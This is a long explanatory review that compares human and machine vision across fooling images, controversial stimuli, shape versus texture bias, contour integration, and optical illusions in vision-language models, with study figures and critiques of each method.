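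Firestone defended the original measure when he reviewed the critique by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal eLife. He compared using the measure to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most of them lose very little. He and Zhou had set out only to refute the claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and he quoted a message in which Nguyen conceded that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Zhou and Firestone were right on that narrow point, but their result doesn't show that people and networks usually interpret such images the same way.

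### Educated guesses

Agreement varied widely between images around the average of five matches in 48. Dujmović and colleagues found that it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. A few images, such as the "chain-link fence", show the object the network named, so they are not deceptive. Others share a colour or a curve with the object the network named, but also with the objects named by several other labels. In the two 48-label tests, the network's label was the most popular human answer for about a quarter of the images or fewer.

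This suggests people were using visible features to rule out labels. If so, they should do worse when all the options share those features. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterned images and four labels for each. One image, which AlexNet labelled a volcano, contains a glowing orange curve, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected from guessing. When the alternatives were random, they chose it 49.8% of the time. AlexNet had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from a thousand options, including "lighter" and "table lamp".

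Four more experiments varied the images:

- For the same ten categories, the researchers compared the fooling images that people had rated most and least like the object. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, though AlexNet was equally confident about both.
- With ten options, people matched the network on 26% of images made to fool a photograph-trained network. On images made to fool a digit network they were close to the 10% expected from guessing, and on the static ones they were no better than guessing.
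- The researchers generated new static images with a gradient method and asked which of three matched a category. People did no better than guessing overall, and no single image beat chance.
- They chose 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. Against similar-looking alternatives, people picked that label less often than chance.

Some of this drop comes from the experiment's design. In the last experiment, the researchers chose the alternatives using labels that other people had suggested for the images, so the wrong options were bound to be attractive. But a network also has those labels among its options, and it still gives the same answer. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make their own test harder by offering the network's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for an image it called a "bagel". But a second choice that AlexNet rates at under 1% isn't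 necessarily the label that most tempts a person.

Differences in the images and procedure may explain why people scored 29% in one static experiment, where chance was 12.5%, but only at chance in the other. Zhou and Firestone note that their images, when viewed closely, have a small, often central "object". Their participants also saw the same eight images on every trial and improved over the trials. They may have learned to rule out images they had already matched, as the blog post suggests.

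None of these tests shows that people see a bagel in an orange blob. Participants scored about the same when told to guess the machine's answer as when asked "What is this?", so they were probably choosing the best fit from the list both times. Zhou and Firestone accept that their tests may measure reasoning more than perception, and that people could hardly name the objects without a list. They add that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can make this distinction, but AlexNet's output can't express it.

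The low agreement on some images is better evidence about perception. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss some computed patterns only because their eyes can't resolve them. That may apply to the altered panda, but hardly to the patterned images. The same software produced both images that people could match to the label and images that they couldn't. The features are plainly visible in both kinds, so people see them but don't treat them as decisive.

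### Images built to split two models

All these experiments compare people with a network on images chosen to fool that network, so they show little about which of several networks is closest to human vision. Ordinary photographs don't settle that either, because accurate networks mostly label them the same way.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed building images that two models classify differently. If model A classifies an image as a 7 and model B classifies it as a 3, a person can't agree with both. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance what the image shows, so the method avoids a weakness of attacks that assume an altered photograph keeps its original label.

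For that pair of digits, they score an image by the smallest of four numbers:

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to a 7 being present, and the score is the smallest of p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3) and 1 − p_B(7). Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7. The four terms are then 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. The score is high only if both models are confident and disagree. The software starts from random noise and adjusts the image along the gradient to raise the score, with a target of at least 0.75.

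Thirty people judged 720 such images, built from nine digit-reading models, along with 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present and could reject all ten, whereas Zhou and Firestone's participants had to pick a label. Another 60 people judged images built from seven models that recognize small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

When both models were ordinary discriminative networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though one network confidently reported a 7 and the other a 3. Training a network on pictures without digits didn't prevent this. When one of the models was generative, the image almost always looked like a digit, usually the one the generative model named. The model that best predicted people's ratings of digits learns separately what each digit looks like, then picks the digit that best accounts for the image.

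This fits Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion about generative models, though the evidence is stronger for digits than for photographs. The model that best predicted people's ratings of the photographs was a hybrid, trained both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are. It did better than the robust models overall, but not significantly so on the controversial images alone. On ordinary digits, discriminative networks predicted people's answers better than the generative models did. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

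### Four robust models and 60 people

Images built to make two robust models disagree were often unrecognizable, which makes them a poor test of where people and models place the boundary between categories such as lion and retriever. Reznik and colleagues (2026) avoided this by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs. BigGAN turns a list of numbers and a mixture of categories into a picture, so even its odd images contain something like an object.

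The search adjusts 130 numbers, of which 128 control the details of the picture and two set the mixture of categories. In each round, the software generates 22 candidate pictures, runs both models on them and moves towards those that model A confidently puts in one category and model B in another. The search needs only the models' outputs, not their gradients.

The researchers used four robust models (two convolutional and two attention-based), which make six pairs. They chose eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. That gives 56 ways to assign one category to model A and a different one to model B. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination of model pair and category assignment, or 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 in total.

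Sixty people then judged 168 images each, with no time limit, so every image received ten judgments. For each image, they chose between the two categories the models had picked and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Who predicts a person's answer | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four robust models | Built to split it from another model | 48.6–51.3% |
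| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four robust models | Built to split two of the other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| One other person, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

On images where all ten people gave the same answer, the four models still matched them only 45% to 55% of the time, so unclear pictures don't explain the models' scores of about 50%. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48% to 53% of their answers, while the majority answer among other observers matched about 93%. On a measure that also took account of confidence, the two convolutional models' answers had a weak positive relationship with people's, and the other two models' answers had no significant relationship.

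### How to read the 50% and the 67%

The figures near 50% come from a deliberately severe test. The two models in a pair always give opposite answers, and people can choose only between those answers, so each choice matches exactly one model. If one model matches people 60% of the time, the other matches them 40% of the time. The average score over the four models is therefore always 50%, however well the models recognize images.

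The experiment could still have identified one model as the best match to people. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four models, with realistic variation between individuals, and that model matched 85% to 88% of the answers on the images built to split it from the others. No model came close to this with real people, and the most uneven split between two models was 58% to 42%, which wasn't significant. So none of the four models' boundaries match people's, but the 50% doesn't mean that a robust model misreads half of all odd pictures.

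The test is also one-sided, because the software searched for each model's weak points and kept the most extreme results, while nobody ran such a search on the human observers. People may also have weak points that only a search aimed at one individual would reveal. The digits that Wei and colleagues tailored to individuals were only a crude attempt at such a search.

The 17 further models give a fairer general estimate because neither they nor the observers played any part in making or choosing the images. Comparing a model with a single person is also better than comparing it with a majority vote, which smooths out individual quirks. Measured this way, the models' agreement with a person is 14 percentage points lower than another person's. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the models exceed chance by a little over half as much as another person does. The models agreed with one another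 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people.

Even this estimate applies only to strange pictures found by searching for disagreement, with two categories to choose from. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary photographs.

Among the 17 models, those that best resisted small perturbations did not respond more like people than the others did. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only for images very close to real photographs. A picture halfway between a lion and a container ship is far outside that range, so the training doesn't determine which label the model gives it.

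## Silhouettes and objects with the wrong surface

AlexNet confidently labelled a pattern of red stitching on white "baseball", though the pattern had nothing else in common with one. A network that relies so heavily on surface detail should also misname real objects when someone changes their surface but keeps their outline. People should still name these objects correctly because they can see the outline. Researchers test both predictions with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, or that have no surface detail at all.

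### The cue-conflict test

The best-known picture of this kind, from Geirhos and colleagues (2019), shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. It is a cue-conflict image, meaning that its shape suggests one answer and its texture (the pattern of its surface) suggests another. A judge who answers "cat" has gone by shape, and one who answers "elephant" has gone by texture. Over a whole set of such images, the usual measure is

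texture bias = texture answers ÷ (texture answers + shape answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 images, naming the shape on 30, the texture on 50 and something else on 20. Its texture bias is 50/80, or 62.5%, and its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%. Anything above 50% counts as a preference. Because the calculation excludes the other 20 answers, a network can have a strong shape bias even if it names very few shapes.

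"Cat" and "elephant" are both defensible answers, unlike "gibbon" for a panda. Studies that count the shape as the correct answer do so because people usually go by shape.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of VGG-19, a convolutional network, on 40 silhouettes filled with the surfaces of other objects. The network's top label matched the shape for only 5 of the 40. The correct shape ranked 209th on average, compared with about 500th if the thousand labels were ranked at random, so the outline had some influence. It had more influence for manufactured and rigid objects than for animals.

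Removing an object's surface may impair networks' recognition less than replacing it. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an earlier experiment in which networks named about 40% of plain silhouettes, though with different pictures. It also notes that the networks in the 2018 study could not classify outline drawings at all and did poorly on glass ornaments, which people recognize easily.

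### Why 87% and 35% are not directly comparable

The two common ways to make a cue-conflict image both have a drawback. Multiplying a grey version of a photograph by the new texture leaves traces of the old surface, such as the cat's eyes. Filling a silhouette with the new texture avoids this, but removes the shading that shows an object's depth. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) started from 3D computer models instead, which let them change the surface and keep the shading. They rendered 100 objects in ten categories, including elephants, bathtubs and mugs, from 12 angles with each of 100 textures. This gave 120,000 shaded images, and they made a flat version of each.

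They tested 125 students and five networks: three versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50, and two transformers, ViT and SWIN.

| Who answered | What they named | Flat images | Shaded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, on average | Shape | 35% | 46% |
| Five networks, on average | Texture | 27% | 19% |
| Students asked for the shape | Shape | 87% | 92% |
| Students asked for the texture | Texture | 56% | About 58% |

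The students and the networks had different tasks. The researchers told the students to name the shape and ignore the surface, then asked for the surface instead in a later block of trials. An ordinary image-recognition network cannot take such instructions and produces one set of probabilities per image. The researchers counted its answer as a shape or a texture answer depending on which category scored highest.

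The answer lists also differed, with students pressing one of ten keys and the networks spreading their probability over a thousand labels. The researchers added up the probabilities of the labels that belonged to each of the ten categories. Fish had eleven labels and mugs had one, so when a network spread its probability widely, fish could score higher simply because it had more labels to add.

Cutler and colleagues argue that the instruction can't explain the gap. Even if every texture answer had been a shape answer, the networks would have scored only 61%, and none of the five would have reached the students' 87%. Their argument leaves out the remaining 39% of images, where the networks named neither cue and an instruction might also have helped.

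A second experiment comes closer to giving a network the instruction. The researchers retrained ViT, the best of the five networks, to name the shape in shaded images. When they adjusted only the last set of weights, which combines features the network already computes, ViT's accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to 97.7%. On flat images, which the retraining had not included, it reached 83.4%, close to the students' 87%. When they let all the weights change, accuracy was above 97% on both kinds of image.

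These scores somewhat overstate the network's ability. The retraining and the test used the same 100 objects, and the test included the images used in retraining, so ViT may have partly learned those particular outlines. The students had only ten practice trials. Even so, ViT reached 83% or more by reweighting its existing features, so those features must already have contained a good deal of information about shape.

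The 52-point gap therefore overstates the difference in ability, because it compares how well people name a shape when asked to with how often networks name it without that instruction. It also doesn't measure what people do without instructions, although Cutler and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people favored shape when the cues conflicted.

Vision-language models accept instructions, so researchers can give them and people the same question. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on matching shapes across pictures. All of them did much better than guessing, but when both the texture and the orientation of a flat shape changed, every model scored below 80%, compared with nearly 100% for people. This suggests that the difference between people and models doesn't come only from the instructions, though newer models may do better.

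### Silhouettes, crosses and broken outlines

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison between people and more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline. A third kind showed many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but destroyed its overall outline.

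This design tests each cue by itself, so a judge doesn't have to choose between two. People did better than the networks whenever recognition depended only on the overall outline. EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* quotes He's conclusion that no model fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition. This standard is demanding, since a model could fail it by doing unusually well on textures. The news reports give no accuracy figures, so they don't show how large the gap was.

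In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026), a German public radio station, reported that networks labelled cats and butterflies as crosswords, window grilles and chain mail, which are reasonable descriptions of the filling. The crosses don't belong to another animal, so a surface can override the outline without imitating another object.

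Breaking up an object's outline also weakens it. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) studied contour integration, the process of joining separate pieces of line into one shape, which people rely on to recognize a cartoon or a cave painting. The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, tested 50 people on objects with varying amounts of their outline missing. According to *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), the study compared people with 1,038 networks across 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. People saw the most fragmented versions first, so they couldn't use a fuller picture to guess what the fragments showed. They were highly accurate even when little of the outline remained, while the models struggled.

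Black-and-white fragments have almost no texture to mislead a network, so the networks' difficulty with them must come from a weakness in assembling shapes rather than a reliance on texture. The same applies to the plain silhouettes in the New York study.

### Shape and texture as separate abilities

A good visual system can use both shape and texture, but the texture-bias formula treats them as competing cues. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object that the score is only relative. A network's shape bias goes up if it gets better at shapes or merely worse at textures.

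Two groups can have a similar texture bias even when one correctly names far more shapes and textures than the other. In Cutler and colleagues' data, the students' scores on flat images give a texture bias of 56 ÷ (56 + 87), or 39%, close to the networks' average of 44%. Yet the students named more than twice as many shapes and about twice as many textures. The formula was not designed for people who answer separate questions about shape and texture, as the students did.

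Doshi and colleagues built a test that a network can't pass just by ignoring texture. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. At each step, the software calculated one change to make the current picture more like the first object and another to make the rearranged picture more like the second, then applied both. The two finished pictures contain the same tiles, so only the arrangement shows which object is present.

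A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs (1 in 81). The 86 models ranged from near that level to near human performance. Two transformers of the same size had almost equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (76% and 75%), but the one trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6% on the pairs, while SigLIP, trained on images paired with text, scored 77.8%. DINOv2, trained on images without labels, scored 61.1%.

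The best models solved the task by combining information from distant parts of the picture. When the researchers let each patch in DINOv2 exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, its score fell sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking only the exchange with nearby patches had little effect. BagNet, a convolutional network that processes only small areas at a time, scored near chance.

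Methods that increase shape bias did little for this ability. One method trains networks on photographs repainted in artists' styles, so that the surface no longer reveals the object. In tests by Doshi and colleagues, it raised shape bias a great deal but hardly changed the score on the rearranged tiles. Adversarial training showed the same pattern. Cutler and colleagues found little gain even in shape bias on their flat images, where training on repainted photographs lowered ResNet-50's texture bias only from 44% to 42%.

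Four of the five networks in the study by Cutler and colleagues preferred shape by the formula's standard, even without shading, so the general claim that networks go by texture also needs qualifying. Networks may also rely on texture partly because of what they have to learn. ImageNet requires a network to distinguish a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which have similar outlines, while the students only had to distinguish objects as different as a bear and a bathtub. People also pay more attention to texture when making fine distinctions.

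Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don’t See Shape* that convolutional networks do have a texture bias, and that it comes from their design. On this view, more data won't remove it, and only designs that combine information across the whole image will. The results for BagNet and DINOv2 support the claim that a network needs long-range connections. But training matters too, because the two transformers that scored 23.6% and 77.8% both had such connections. Cutler and colleagues also found that retraining could almost eliminate texture errors on a fixed set of objects, although they used a transformer.

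The strong scores on rearranged tiles are compatible with the New York study. In that study, networks trained on images and text were more human-like overall than ordinary networks, but dpa-AFX reports that they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or shown alone. A tile picture of a wolf still has painted detail inside its outline, while a silhouette has none. A model can probably learn to use the arrangement of such details without becoming equally good at recognizing an object from its outline alone.

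### Changes that mislead networks and changes that mislead people

To test what older networks use when there is no texture, Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes that the networks had named correctly. In one set they moved the parts around, which destroyed the overall shape but left many of the edges intact. In the other they kept the overall shape and altered the edges. Rearranging the parts made the silhouettes harder for people to recognize, while altering the edges made them harder for the networks. The networks had evidently been using shape in the form of short stretches of contour. "Texture bias" is therefore an incomplete name for their weakness, which includes a reliance on local detail of any kind.

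Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, found a similar difference with animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. This made the animals harder for people to recognize, but not for the networks. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and that a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement.

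The changes most likely to mislead a network leave the outline readable but alter the details, by giving the object an unfamiliar surface, filling it with small marks or roughening its edge. People resist these changes well because they can still see the outline, whereas military camouflage fools them by hiding it. They have more trouble when the parts are out of place or when the outline reveals little about the object. In the study by Cutler and colleagues, students named 95% of objects seen from the front or side, with or without shading. For objects facing away from them, they named 94% with shading but only 85% without it.

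Shading helped the networks in a different way, raising their accuracy by 12 percentage points for the familiar views and by 8 for the views from behind. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's depth, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern, which helps them most with views that are common in their training photographs.

The New York team argues that these differences matter for robots and self-driving cars because people fall back on the rough silhouette in fog, at dusk or when something blocks part of the view. That is plausible, but static images of everyday objects can't show how often a car would make such an error. The best recent models also use the arrangement of parts much better than the networks of 2018 did.

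A network's steady performance on rearranged silhouettes is also not always a strength. A person who hesitates over a bear whose lower half faces the wrong way has noticed the change, while a network that confidently labels it "bear" has given the expected answer without detecting the change.

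## Optical illusions

People misjudge optical illusions even though nobody has altered the image, and they tend to err in the same direction. A ruler or a light meter gives the right answer. Many vision-language models also answer questions about famous illusions correctly, but some keep giving the same answer after someone has edited the picture to make that answer wrong.

### Two classic illusions

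The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with an arrowhead at each end and the other with the arrowheads reversed, so that the fins spread out beyond the line. The line with the spreading fins looks longer to people, even after they have measured both.

The best-known explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from the psychologist Richard Gregory. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. Distant objects cast smaller images in the eye, and the visual system compensates by treating whatever seems farther away as larger. Gregory proposed that it wrongly applies the same correction to a flat drawing. His explanation is disputed, partly because the illusion also works when the fins are replaced with circles, which don't look like corners.

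In simultaneous contrast, two identical grey squares lie on backgrounds, one dark and one light. People report that the square on the dark background is lighter. The usual explanation starts in the eye, where many cells respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings, so the same grey produces a stronger response on a dark background. Judging a surface against its surroundings normally helps people because it cancels out changes in overall lighting.

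### Editing a familiar illusion

Both figures appear with their explanations in many textbooks and web pages. A model that answers "the lines are equal" may have compared them, or it may have recognized the figure and repeated the published answer. Researchers can test which by editing the picture. If they lengthen one of the lines, the familiar answer becomes wrong. If they remove the fins, they can check whether the model can compare two plain lines at all.

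In an early study of this kind, *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that vision-language models report illusions where there are none.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a larger test called VI-Probe. They started from 27 classic illusions and altered each picture at ten strengths so that the correct answer changed. They also made a control version of every picture, with the misleading context removed. For each picture they asked two opposite questions, such as whether two lines are the same and whether they are different, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Guessing each answer separately would score 25%, and guessing while keeping the two answers consistent would score 50%.

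| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original without the context | Altered without the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.5% | 32.7% | 93.8% | 28.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% accuracy across original and altered illusions, but they behaved quite differently. GPT-5 scored 4.5% on the altered illusions, far below chance, so its errors were systematic. Sun and colleagues conclude that it was recalling the familiar answer.

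Recall is only part of the problem, because GPT-5 also failed on about half of the control pictures, which were altered but had no misleading context. In those cases it either missed the difference or answered "same" by default. Adding the context lowered its score by a further 48 percentage points. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score by 22 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better with the context. Recall therefore explains GPT-5's failures much better than Qwen's.

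Sun and colleagues divide each model's drop in accuracy on illusions by its drop on controls. They take any ratio above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision. GPT-5's ratio is 1.97 (87.3 ÷ 44.3). Low ratios are harder to interpret. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.13, but it got only 22% of the original illusions right, so its accuracy on them could not fall much further.

The researchers also had people judge some of the pictures, and marked the strength at which people detected about 95% of the changes. Most models already failed on the illusions at weaker strengths. This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because the models' accuracy generally fell as the alterations grew stronger, even on the controls, although a larger real difference should be easier to see.

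Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered pictures of size illusions by 64 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues describe this as a switch from memory to visual analysis, but careful visual analysis should also have given the right answer on the originals. GPT-5 may instead have changed its default answer from "same" to "different", or it may have started to misjudge the originals as people do.

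All 15 models tested date from 2025. Newer models are stronger overall, but errors in visual perception still accounted for most of the wrong answers on Google's Humanity's First Exam.

### Adding tools in the 2026 DataCV challenge

The DataCV challenge, a contest at the computer-vision conference CVPR, used the VI-Probe illusions for one of its tasks. Entrants had to improve a model's answers without retraining it or using software that simply measured the picture and calculated the answer.

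*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding in Vision-Language* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed team's method. The team edited each picture to weaken the illusion before giving it to a model. To compare two circles, for example, their software removed the surroundings, flipped the left half of the picture and laid it over the right half. If the circles differed in size, a ring appeared around the edge. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered five times, and the team used the majority answer.

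This system scored 90.5% on the 630 test pictures, with 98.6% on original illusions and 82.4% on altered ones. On a small sample with hand-checked answers, Claude scored 63% when asked directly, 75% after general sharpening and contrast enhancement, and 98% with the full system. The team tailored the edits and instructions to each type of illusion. For the Müller-Lyer lines, they told Claude to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic", which favors the familiar answer, "equal". The scores therefore show how well Claude does after people have removed most of the illusion for it.

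In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models tools to draw lines, crop regions and place them side by side. To check whether a line was straight, the model would draw a straight line next to it and zoom in. It usually put the new line in the right place, but it often reported that the original line was straight even when the two visibly diverged.

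Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on original illusions and well below chance on altered ones. Wang and Wang suspect that the training data are the cause, since nearly every illusion online is genuine. If so, the models have had little chance to learn that a picture can resemble an illusion without being one.

### Asking what is true and asking how it looks

People can know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal and still say that one looks longer. Most tests of models don't separate these two judgments. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, separated them in October by asking about the same pictures in eight ways. One question was which line is actually longer. The others were about how the picture looks, and some of these followed a warning, the name of the illusion, the true answer or a false statement.

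Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions so that models couldn't match them to a stored image. Each illusion had a reversed version, which should bias the answer in the opposite direction, and a control version without the misleading context. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered with and without extended reasoning, giving 460,800 answers in total.

When the question was about the physical fact, the models gave the illusory answer 0.4% to 13% of the time. When it was about appearance, they gave the illusory answer 71% to 89% of the time, even after Watanabe had told them that the two lines were the same length.

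Part of that figure comes from the wording, because a question like "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick one. Watanabe therefore counted how many of the answers that named a side named the one people would choose. Because the reversed pictures cancel out any habit of answering "top" or "left", a model that the illusion doesn't influence should score 50%. After being told the truth, Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 85%, and Haiku without extended reasoning scored 55%. For the Müller-Lyer lines and simultaneous contrast, nearly all of Sonnet's side answers matched the human choice. For the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, its side answers showed no clear direction.

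Some of the models' answers clearly came from recognizing the figure. The Kanizsa triangle consists of three notched discs that make people see a triangle with no outline. When the notches face outwards, people see no triangle, but the models reported one 90% to 100% of the time. They also said that still patterns seemed to move even when Watanabe had removed the feature that causes the effect.

Watanabe found that the picture itself influenced Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions. Sonnet may process the lines in a way that makes one seem longer, or it may have learned that people call the line with spreading fins longer, a rule it could apply to any new drawing. Watanabe accepts that the data can't separate these explanations. The study had no human participants and took the expected answers from earlier research.

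The study also does not show that newer models have overcome the problem VI-Probe exposed. Sonnet correctly identified real 10% differences in size or brightness at least 99% of the time, but those differences appeared only in control pictures. In most of the illusions, "same" was the correct answer to the factual question, so a model could answer correctly from memory.

### An illusion that depends on what came before

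In the motion aftereffect, motion seen earlier misleads the viewer. After someone watches a pattern drift to the right, a stationary object seems to lie slightly to the left of its true position. A team at York University in Toronto tested whether people, monkeys and networks all show this shift. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reported the study's publication in *Current Biology* in October.

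*The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object* (preprint, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment with 79 people. One group watched stripes drift right for 30 seconds, another watched them drift left, and a third saw no stripes. Everyone then saw pictures for a tenth of a second each and clicked where the object's centre had been. Compared with the third group, people placed objects 0.20° farther left after rightward motion and 0.13° farther right after leftward motion. The total difference of 0.33° is about 4% of the picture's width.

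The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps recognize objects, in two macaques. They fitted a formula that estimated an object's position from the neural activity, then applied it to recordings made after the monkeys had watched moving stripes. The estimate shifted 0.71° to the left after rightward motion, but the 0.14° shift to the right after leftward motion was not statistically significant. The monkeys did not report what they saw, so the recordings show a change in the brain's position signal but not whether the animals perceived a shift.

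Ordinary image networks cannot show the effect, because they process each picture separately and keep no trace of the stripes. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore tried three ways to give networks a history:

- They made the units in five image networks tire during the stripes, at rates measured in the monkeys' neurons. The position estimates shifted by less than 0.002°.
- They tested ConvRNN, an image network with feedback connections. It also shifted by less than 0.002°.
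- They tested SlowFast, a network trained to recognize actions in video. It shifted by 0.019° in the human direction, about a seventeenth of the human effect.

The title of an earlier York conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video*, can be read as reporting the effect in SlowFast too, but any effect there is tiny in the later results.

The researchers could produce the shift by applying the changes measured in the monkeys' neurons to the networks' internal signals. This shows that the networks' signals can represent the shift, but the networks did not produce it on their own. The researchers suggest building networks that combine motion and shape more closely. Nautilus' *Human Vision Has Quirks That AI Can’t Match* points out that nobody has tested this proposal, or shown that reproducing the illusion would improve a network's performance.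 The study also doesn't establish how newer video models would respond, since SlowFast was its only network trained on video.

### Are machines immune?

Sun and colleagues note that correct answers about famous figures can give the impression that models see through illusions. Other networks do reproduce some illusions, including motion illusions, so the York results do not show that machines in general are immune.

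A Japanese team led by Watanabe trained neural networks to predict the next frame of a video, following a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see. The National Institute for Basic Biology's *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018) reports that these networks reproduced illusory motion, the impression of movement that some still pictures give people.

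In 2026 Kyohei Ueda, Lana Sinapayen and Watanabe turned to Benham's top, a black-and-white disc on which people see faint colours when it spins (National Institute for Basic Biology, 2026). They trained a network on natural videos, including walks filmed from a person's point of view (Nautilus, *AI Can See Optical Illusions*, 2026). When they showed it the spinning disc, the frames it predicted contained faint colours. Moving the arcs on the disc or reversing the spin changed the colours much as it does for people. Researchers still don't know how the brain produces these colours, according to the abstract of the study, *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions*.

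This is stronger evidence of a shared error than a chatbot's answer, because the network had no captions from which to learn what people report seeing. The colours emerged from predicting the next frame. That doesn't prove that human brains produce them in the same way, or that the network experiences colour.

Wang and Wang doubt that vision-language models inherit human illusions. They argue that the models err only towards the familiar answer, whereas changing a figure's design can make people err in either direction. Watanabe's reversed pictures weaken this argument, since Sonnet's answers about appearance often reversed along with the illusion. It is therefore wrong to claim that AI vision systems are immune to illusions, although it remains unclear whether vision-language models' human-like answers come from vision or from learned descriptions.

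### Misleading photographs and hidden pictures

Unedited photographs can also mislead. In one, the surface of the milk in a full mug looks like the base of an upside-down mug. For *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gathered 904 such photographs, many from online collections of illusions, and tested 20 models in 27 configurations. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gives about 50%, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68% and GPT-5.5 scored 52%. Extra reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

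The models did worse when they had to plan actions, such as putting a straw in the mug. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded at 64% of these tasks and GPT-5.5 at 44%. Another Gemini model drafted the questions and graded the written answers, which may have favored Gemini, although people checked the questions.

Other pictures contain a second image that appears only when the viewer looks in a different way. An image generator can arrange the light and dark areas of a landscape so that they form a word. Up close, the viewer mainly sees trees and rocks. If the viewer shrinks the picture or steps back, the fine detail blurs and the word stands out. Both readings are correct, so a viewer fails by missing either one.

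*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) studies pictures that hide hateful words and symbols, which people can often read but automatic filters miss. In earlier tests it cites, six content-moderation systems detected at most about a quarter of the hidden messages. Nine vision-language models, including GPT-4o, detected at most 10.2%, even when the prompt mentioned illusions.

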